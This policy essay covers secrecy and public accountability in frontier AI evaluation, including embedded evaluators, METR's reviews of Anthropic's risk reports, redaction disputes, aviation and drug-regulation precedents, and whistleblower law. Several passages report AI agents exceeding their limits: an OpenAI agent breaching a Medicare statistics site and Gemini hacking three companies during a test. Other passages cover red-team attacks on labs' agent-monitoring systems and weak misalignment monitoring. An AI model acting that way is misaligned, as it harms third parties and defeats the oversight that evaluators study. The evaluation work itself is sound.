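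Six METR researchers have started work at Anthropic. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

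Evaluators with inside access can test a safeguard instead of reading a description of it. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. One person from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

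Developers can also discover their own mistakes while preparing material for outsiders. In August, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR when it found a set that its earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth hacking incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It might not have found the fourth incident so soon if it had not been gathering files for METR.

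The main risk to the developer is what evaluators remember. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they did not reach sensitive information.

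Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Six people also cannot read everything in a company that size, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look.

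### Conclusions without the evidence

An evaluator who has seen confidential evidence may be able to publish little more than a judgement about it. Whether readers should accept that judgement depends partly on how much room the evidence leaves for disagreement. Readers must trust the evaluator much more to accept that catastrophic risk is low than to accept the simple fact that a developer ran a particular safety test.

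METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic was one of the harder cases. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same files, and outsiders would have had little basis for choosing between the two.

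An evaluator can still correct a misleading impression. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from Anthropic's private risk report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a research speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

Evaluators can also check redactions on the public's behalf, which no state official in California or New York routinely does. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and judged the cuts against four criteria.

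Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can. She accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but does not want them to have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions too. If evaluators publish only conclusions, she says, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She concedes that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

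Evaluators may also soften a report to keep companies involved. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. The companies received a draft of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as advance notice but had no right to approve it. However, a company could leave the study without a public announcement, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims. METR said that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

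### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

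The companies worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take what they learned to a rival. Another person told Reuters that the information a developer most wants to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters published its story on 13 October.

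Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed confidential details and evaluators could say so when the cuts were large.

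Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic published its terms for METR. Сизов reports that Anthropic gave up any right to veto publication, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

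These terms are considerably better for readers than a veto, which could keep the public from ever learning that a report existed. If the company can only redact, the evaluator can at least point out the gap. The terms also give Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, because METR could publicly object.

But METR worked under wider restrictions in the reports that followed. Anthropic had the right to veto a review that METR published on 20 October, but did not use it. In the study of AI-assisted research, published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader category than the examples it gave in October. METR may have agreed to do the work before the new terms applied. It is hard to know how narrow the new categories are in practice until METR publishes more assessments.

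Other evaluators may not get the same terms. In September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). If Anthropic treats Accenture as a new firm, it could insist on approving Accenture's reports. When Anthropic made the announcement, there were no common standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

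### Observers and bans on working at two labs

Reuters also described two measures under discussion to stop evaluators from leaking secrets. The developer's employees would watch embedded teams work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time.

An observer from the company could deter an evaluator from copying files and explain unfamiliar data. But an engineer who thinks the company is ignoring a danger will be less willing to tell an evaluator about it while a colleague is listening. The observer would also learn what the evaluators were investigating before they had finished, which would give managers time to prepare an explanation or alter the records.

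Developers could log which files an evaluator opens and examine the log only if they suspect a leak. This could give them much of the protection that an observer would. For especially sensitive material, such as the code for a new architecture, an observer seems reasonable if the evaluators can still interview staff in private.

The effect of a ban on working at two labs depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. A ban that applies only to individuals is fairly easy to comply with. An evaluation organisation with twelve suitable people could place six at Anthropic and six at OpenAI, and use internal rules like METR's to stop the two teams from discussing unreleased models with each other. But nobody on either team could directly compare the two companies' safeguards, and someone who has seen good monitoring at one company may be quicker to notice poor monitoring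 at another.

A ban on organisations would do more harm. An evaluator embedded at only one developer would depend on that developer for all its inside access and perhaps most of its income, which would give it a strong reason to avoid a harsh report. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so each developer might also end up with its own evaluator, using its own methods, and regulators would struggle to compare the results.

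Neither kind of ban would stop someone from leaving Anthropic on Friday and starting at OpenAI on Monday. If the concern is what people remember, a cooling-off period between placements would help more than a ban on simultaneous work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review, published on 20 October, shows what an evaluator can do with a confidential document and no other access. Anthropic had published its risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards such as monitoring would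 probably limit much of the harm if they did.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report but did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic asked for no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

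METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. However, it attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is less reassuring than simple agreement, because each new model is likely to be more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

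The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review therefore know to be more sceptical of the monitoring, but without the examples they cannot tell how serious its weaknesses are.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it had no logs to compare with the company's account and could not test the monitoring, so it would probably also have missed a failure that Anthropic had overlooked.

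METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic in other reviews. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. At the same time, it published an updated review reflecting changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An evaluator's criticism may therefore lead a developer to improve its report, even though the evaluator has no power to require changes.

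### Could a regulator rely on these reports?

A regulator could use a report like METR's to decide where to look, but should not treat it as a replacement for its own access to the evidence. If the regulator later fined the developer, it would have to prove what the developer had done, and an evaluator's opinion with the supporting facts removed would be weak evidence in court.

Another problem is that a developer that can choose among several evaluators has an incentive to avoid the harshest. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Inside access does not resolve the scientific doubts. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

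Payment creates a similar incentive. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluations directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

METR depends less on developers' money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which would need to consider these relationships if it relied on METR's judgement of a particular company.

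Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is a useful precedent. It lets financial regulators require a report on a firm by an outside expert. The regulator sets the subject of the report and either approves the expert or appoints one itself, so the firm cannot simply choose a lenient reviewer. The firm pays in both cases and cannot withhold the report from the regulator.

An AI authority could adapt this by choosing the evaluator and paying it from a levy on all large developers. The evaluator would give the authority its full conclusions, and officials could read the supporting evidence at the developer's office. The authority would take fingerprints of the important files and copy only those it needed for a decision or a court case. It would then hold far fewer secrets than if it collected every file, but could still check the evaluator's most important findings itself.

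## Weighing secrecy against public accountability

Even if officials or evaluators can read a developer's secrets, how much everyone else should learn remains an open question. Developers and their trade groups argue that companies report problems more honestly in private and invest more when rivals cannot copy them. They also argue that published details could help hackers and weapon makers. Academics and campaign groups reply that outsiders catch mistakes, voters need information to judge regulators, and customers and rivals can act on a warning. They also worry that a company will call any embarrassing risk a trade secret.

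The frontier AI laws are too new to test most of these claims. Aviation and medicine offer better evidence, although neither industry is much like AI.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

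The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and its analysts remove the names of people and companies from each report. They send alerts to organisations that can fix a hazard and put many of the reports in a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. NASA says that no reporter's identity has ever leaked.

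NASA publishes what happened but withholds the identity of whoever made the mistake. The three state AI laws keep the whole incident report secret and provide for the public release of only anonymised statistics.

NASA received 92,228 reports in 2015 and more than 106,000 in 2023, an increase of about 15%. The system was confidential throughout, so the increase does not show that confidentiality encourages reporting.

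Denmark provides a better test because it changed its rules. Before August 2001, journalists could obtain pilots' reports, and prosecutors could use them. A new law made it illegal for officials to disclose the reports and barred prosecutions based on them. Over the next two years, flight safety reports increased by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). But the same law made reporting compulsory, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from secrecy, immunity or the new duty to report. Danish officials still published a yearly analysis of the reports and the actions they had taken in response.

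This evidence carries over only partly to AI developers. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders and received 3,617 reports in 2002, so removing a name usually hid the person, but it often would not hide one of five or so developers. A pilot who admits a mistake also risks a career, while a developer is a company with a legal duty to report. The state AI laws offer developers confidentiality but not immunity, so a developer may still hesitate to report for fear of enforcement by the attorney general. The aviation model would probably suit AI companies' employees better than the companies.

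Being able to report incidents privately did not make developers report them promptly in 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

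*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, accepts that incident reports can be confidential. But it suggests letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers, something airlines lacked in 1974. It also warns that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Encouraging candour is a good reason to protect people who report incidents and to give companies time to investigate, but a much weaker reason to keep the lessons secret permanently.

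### Investment, security and misuse

Companies have less reason to develop a new method if rivals can copy it quickly. Suppose a training method costs $50 million to develop and earns $10 million for each month that only one developer has it. If rivals would discover it independently after nine months, the method earns $90 million, a profit of $40 million. If the developer has to publish it at launch and rivals take three months to copy it, the method earns only $30 million, a loss of $20 million.

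This is a strong argument for protecting methods, but most safety findings are not methods. A rival that learns a model failed a safety test gains useful information about a competitor but little it can copy. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers can publish what their competitors already know with little harm to themselves, and can give more sensitive information to the government if the government's security is good. The break-ins at American financial regulators show that this condition is hard to meet.

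According to *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*, drug companies feared that a rival could copy a published trial report and use it to win approval in another country. An AI company gains much less from copying another's safety report, because the report describes a different model.

Business groups also argue that publication would help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that obscurity is a poor defence, and that developers can describe risks in general terms, especially risks already demonstrated in other models. They recommend that developers first report specific weaknesses to the people who can fix them, as software companies often do.

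Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed works well when one company can repair it in a week. It is harder with a jailbreak, because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models and publication would have to wait for the slowest company to fix it. It doesn't work for a description of who can access the computers that store a model's weights, because that description would remain useful to a thief until the developer changed who has access.

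Preventing misuse is the least controversial reason for secrecy. The public doesn't need to read a model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus, but it does have an interest in knowing that the model gave such instructions, how often, and whether the developer fixed the problem. A developer can publish all of that without releasing the transcript.

### What outsiders found in medical data

Medicine offers the best evidence that outsiders find errors. Drug companies send regulators clinical study reports, which often run to more than 1,000 pages per trial and contain far more than journal articles do. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?* (Rohner, Grabik and colleagues, 2017) used these reports to study drugs that treat anaemia in cancer patients.

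On one measure of patients' quality of life, an improvement of four points or more is large enough to matter clinically. The average improvement was 5.51 points in eight published comparisons but 0.20 in six unpublished ones. Combining all fourteen reduced the estimate to 3.21, below the four-point threshold.

The study supports giving outsiders access more directly than it supports publication, because the researchers read the reports under strict confidentiality and two of the researchers worked at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). They found reports for only 17 of 94 relevant trials. Where the journals and the reports both covered an outcome, they often differed, but the differences had little effect on the overall estimates. The important errors arose because some results were never published. An AI developer could create the same kind of error by publishing accurate results from eight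 safety tests and leaving out six others.

Outsiders often cannot get this material by asking the company. Germany's institute for assessing treatments routinely asked manufacturers for full study reports, but *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* found that the institute had them for less than 40% of the studies it assessed. When the maker of an inhaled insulin refused to cooperate in 2007, EMA also refused the institute's request because the manufacturer had not consented.

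EMA later changed its policy. *Open data 5 years on* reports that in 2011 the agency gave independent reviewers 16 unredacted reports on the flu drug Tamiflu, totalling 25,453 pages, within four months. In 2014, after governments had spent heavily on stockpiling the drug, the reviewers concluded that it shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

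Since October 2016, EMA has published many clinical reports without waiting for a request. Companies can propose redactions to protect confidential commercial information, but EMA decides whether to allow them. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers 54 applications and about 1.3 million pages. EMA rejected 345 (76%) of the companies' 454 claims of commercial confidentiality. Of those 345, 216 lacked sufficient justification and 172 concerned information that was already public, with some failing for both reasons. Only 134 pages had commercial redactions, about one in 10,000.

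The successful claims mostly concerned the recipe for a drug, laboratory methods and plans for future products. The AI equivalents would be training methods, test designs and research plans.

These numbers are good evidence that companies claim too much when they expect someone else to make the final decision, and companies may claim even more when nobody checks. The numbers do not show that one page in 10,000 would be the right amount to redact from a European Model Report. EMA's policy covers clinical results and leaves out the manufacturing sections, which contain many of a drug company's secrets. Patents and other legal protections also stop rivals from simply copying a new drug, while an AI developer usually has only secrecy and a head start to protect a training method.

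Competitors read what regulators publish. In a 2017 survey, 62% of the 131 people who responded about the European Medicines Agency (EMA) website were connected to the drug industry, and some said they were checking on competitors. In 2025 EMA received 732 requests for access to documents, most of them from drug companies, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. Drug companies have kept submitting their reports, but they must do so to sell new drugs across the EU, so their compliance is little evidence of whether publication discourages research.

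Publication also requires staff. The European Medicines Agency stopped publishing most new clinical data at the end of 2018, when it was moving to the Netherlands after Brexit, and did not resume until 2023. A five-year gap would cover several generations of AI models.

### Voters, customers and rivals

In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco and energy industries to argue for public transparency. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they funded campaigns to make the science look uncertain. The first American regulation, in 1966, required only a mild warning on cigarette packets, and the companies fought stronger ones. Energy companies produced fairly accurate forecasts of global warming while telling the public that the science was speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

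In both cases the companies misled the government as well as the public, so confidential filings would have helped. But a health official who had read the tobacco research in confidence would have struggled to persuade smokers to quit, or legislators to act, without being able to show them the evidence. A Cal OES official who read an alarming internal-use summary would face the same problem.

Secret filings also make it hard to judge the officials who receive them. If a summary warned of a serious risk and nobody at the agency read it, the public would probably never know. The White House's refusal to publish its testing framework shows that governments may have their own reasons for secrecy.

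The EMA hoped that publication would build trust in its decisions, and about three-quarters of respondents to its survey agreed that it would. But most of them worked in or around the drug industry and had chosen to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of what ordinary voters think.

SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for future laws. In the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer and colleagues write that governments that act early may adopt bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Evidence about AI risks would help, but legislators in other states cannot use a summary that only a few Californian officials may read.

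If customers and rivals knew more, they could put pressure on developers. Bommasani and colleagues hope that published and verified safety practices would create a "race to the top". That is plausible for a hospital choosing between two models with similar abilities, but less so for a customer who wants the most capable model. It cannot work for a model used only inside the company that built it, because that model has no customers.

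### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company out of 100, giving a point for each item it adequately discloses, such as its sources of training data or its methods for testing risks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies.

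The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The researchers changed the criteria and scored a different set of companies, which may explain much of the fall. However, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

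IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. None of the three is a leading frontier developer, so they may also have less to lose by publishing. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Bad publicity therefore seems to push companies to disclose some information, but not much more than they need to avoid it.

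The 2024 edition provides some of the best evidence against broad claims of secrecy. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Evidently, they didn't consider everything they had left unpublished a valuable secret, and some of it was unpublished because nobody had asked for it in a way that made answering worthwhile.

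The index counts disclosures and does not measure safety, so a company could score well and still omit its most worrying test result. The 2025 edition came out before California's law took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has helped. The index is also not independent of the California report, which relies on the 2024 edition for its figures. Rishi Bommasani was a leading writer of both the index and the report.

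### When employees may reveal secrets

Whistleblower laws let some people reveal secrets that a company could otherwise protect. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

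The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list excludes journalists and Cal OES, although Cal OES receives the company's filings. California's general whistleblower law fills part of that gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who fears a smaller disaster would need to identify a broken law to get whistleblower protection. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although they do much of the testing of AI models. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law covers contractors and former employees.

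The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity also covers people who aren't employees, such as contractors.

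The two American laws do not cover all the same disclosures. A safety researcher may believe that a model is extremely dangerous but that the company has obeyed every law. SB 53 should protect the researcher's job if they tell the attorney general, but the federal immunity may not apply because they are not reporting a violation. They would be safer leaving the training details out of the report. SB 53 narrowed this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to fail to follow its own published framework.

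The EU equivalent is the Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937), which the AI Act applies to reports of violations of the Act. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the whistleblower reasonably believes it is necessary to expose the violation. Whistleblowers can report within the company or go straight to the authorities, including the AI Office.

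Unlike either American law, the directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A whistleblower can go public if the authorities have not acted appropriately within about three months (six in some cases) or if there is an imminent danger to the public. National laws put the directive into effect, so it may do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fires them.

All these protections work only if someone knows about a problem and is willing to risk a well-paid career. They are a useful check on a dishonest filing, but they cannot replace routine disclosure. Under most of them, the information goes to officials, so the public still relies on those officials to act.

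### Rules between secrecy and publication

Legislators could set different rules for different parts of a document, such as requiring a developer to publish its conclusions while keeping its methods secret. This would protect the developer from copying and keep dangerous details from people who might misuse them, but readers could not check the conclusions. The anaemia drugs, for example, looked worthwhile in the published results but much less so in the full set. An authority could reduce this problem by letting independent researchers re-analyse the full results in confidence, as Rohner and colleagues did, and publish what they find. METR has done similar work for Anthropic, though under restrictions the company agreed to.

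A fixed delay before publication makes sense for methods and plans, because many AI secrets lose value quickly. In the earlier example, rivals would have discovered the training method nine months after launch anyway. If the developer published it six months after launch and rivals needed three months to copy it, they would have it no sooner, and the developer would lose nothing. A delay makes much less sense for safety warnings, because a warning that arrives six months late may concern a model that most users have already replaced.

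The publication delay should run from the date of the filing. If it ran from the model's release, a developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use would never have to publish anything about it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) faced a similar problem with drugs that never reach the market, and its policy also covers applications that companies withdraw. EMA's *Clinical data publication* page lists a target of publishing the data 150 days after the withdrawal letter.

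An independent reviewer could decide which redactions to allow. This would most directly address companies that hide risks by labeling them commercially confidential, as EMA's rejection of three-quarters of claims suggests. EMA considered only about eight claims per application on average, so the work need not be overwhelming. But a reviewer who sees only the original document could not catch a failed test that the developer left out of it.

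The simplest option is to publish how many redactions each developer makes, and on what grounds. If one company cites public safety for 90% of its redactions and its rivals cite it for 20%, officials would know whose redactions to examine. The count would reveal no secrets, but it could mislead, because a company that removes 40 single numbers would look worse than one that removes three whole chapters. Also publishing the share of words removed would fix that, though a developer could still improve its figures by writing a vaguer document.

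These rules work better in combination. An authority might set a different rule for each kind of information, for example:

| Information | What the public would see | What would stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | All main results, at release | Test questions still in use |
| Incidents | What went wrong, within 90 days, or at once if people need to protect themselves | Names of staff, and weaknesses that nobody has fixed |
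| Risks from internal models | The main conclusions, six months after filing | Research plans and unannounced product names |
| Training methods | A description, two years after filing | Methods that an independent reviewer agrees are still valuable |
| Security arrangements | Whether an outside expert found them adequate | The details, for as long as the developer uses them |
| Weapons-related transcripts | Scores and the number of dangerous answers | The transcripts, permanently |

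Anonymity would probably fail because there are so few developers, so it might be better to name the company involved in an incident and give it 90 days to investigate. Some developers would then report less candidly, so the authority would need to check their reports against other evidence, such as logs and employees' accounts.

Publishing training methods would carry the greatest legal risk in the United States, because a court could treat it as a taking even if the state had announced the schedule in advance. A cautious legislature could leave training methods out of the schedule. The public would lose fairly little, because people can usually judge a model's dangers from what it does without knowing exactly how the company made it.
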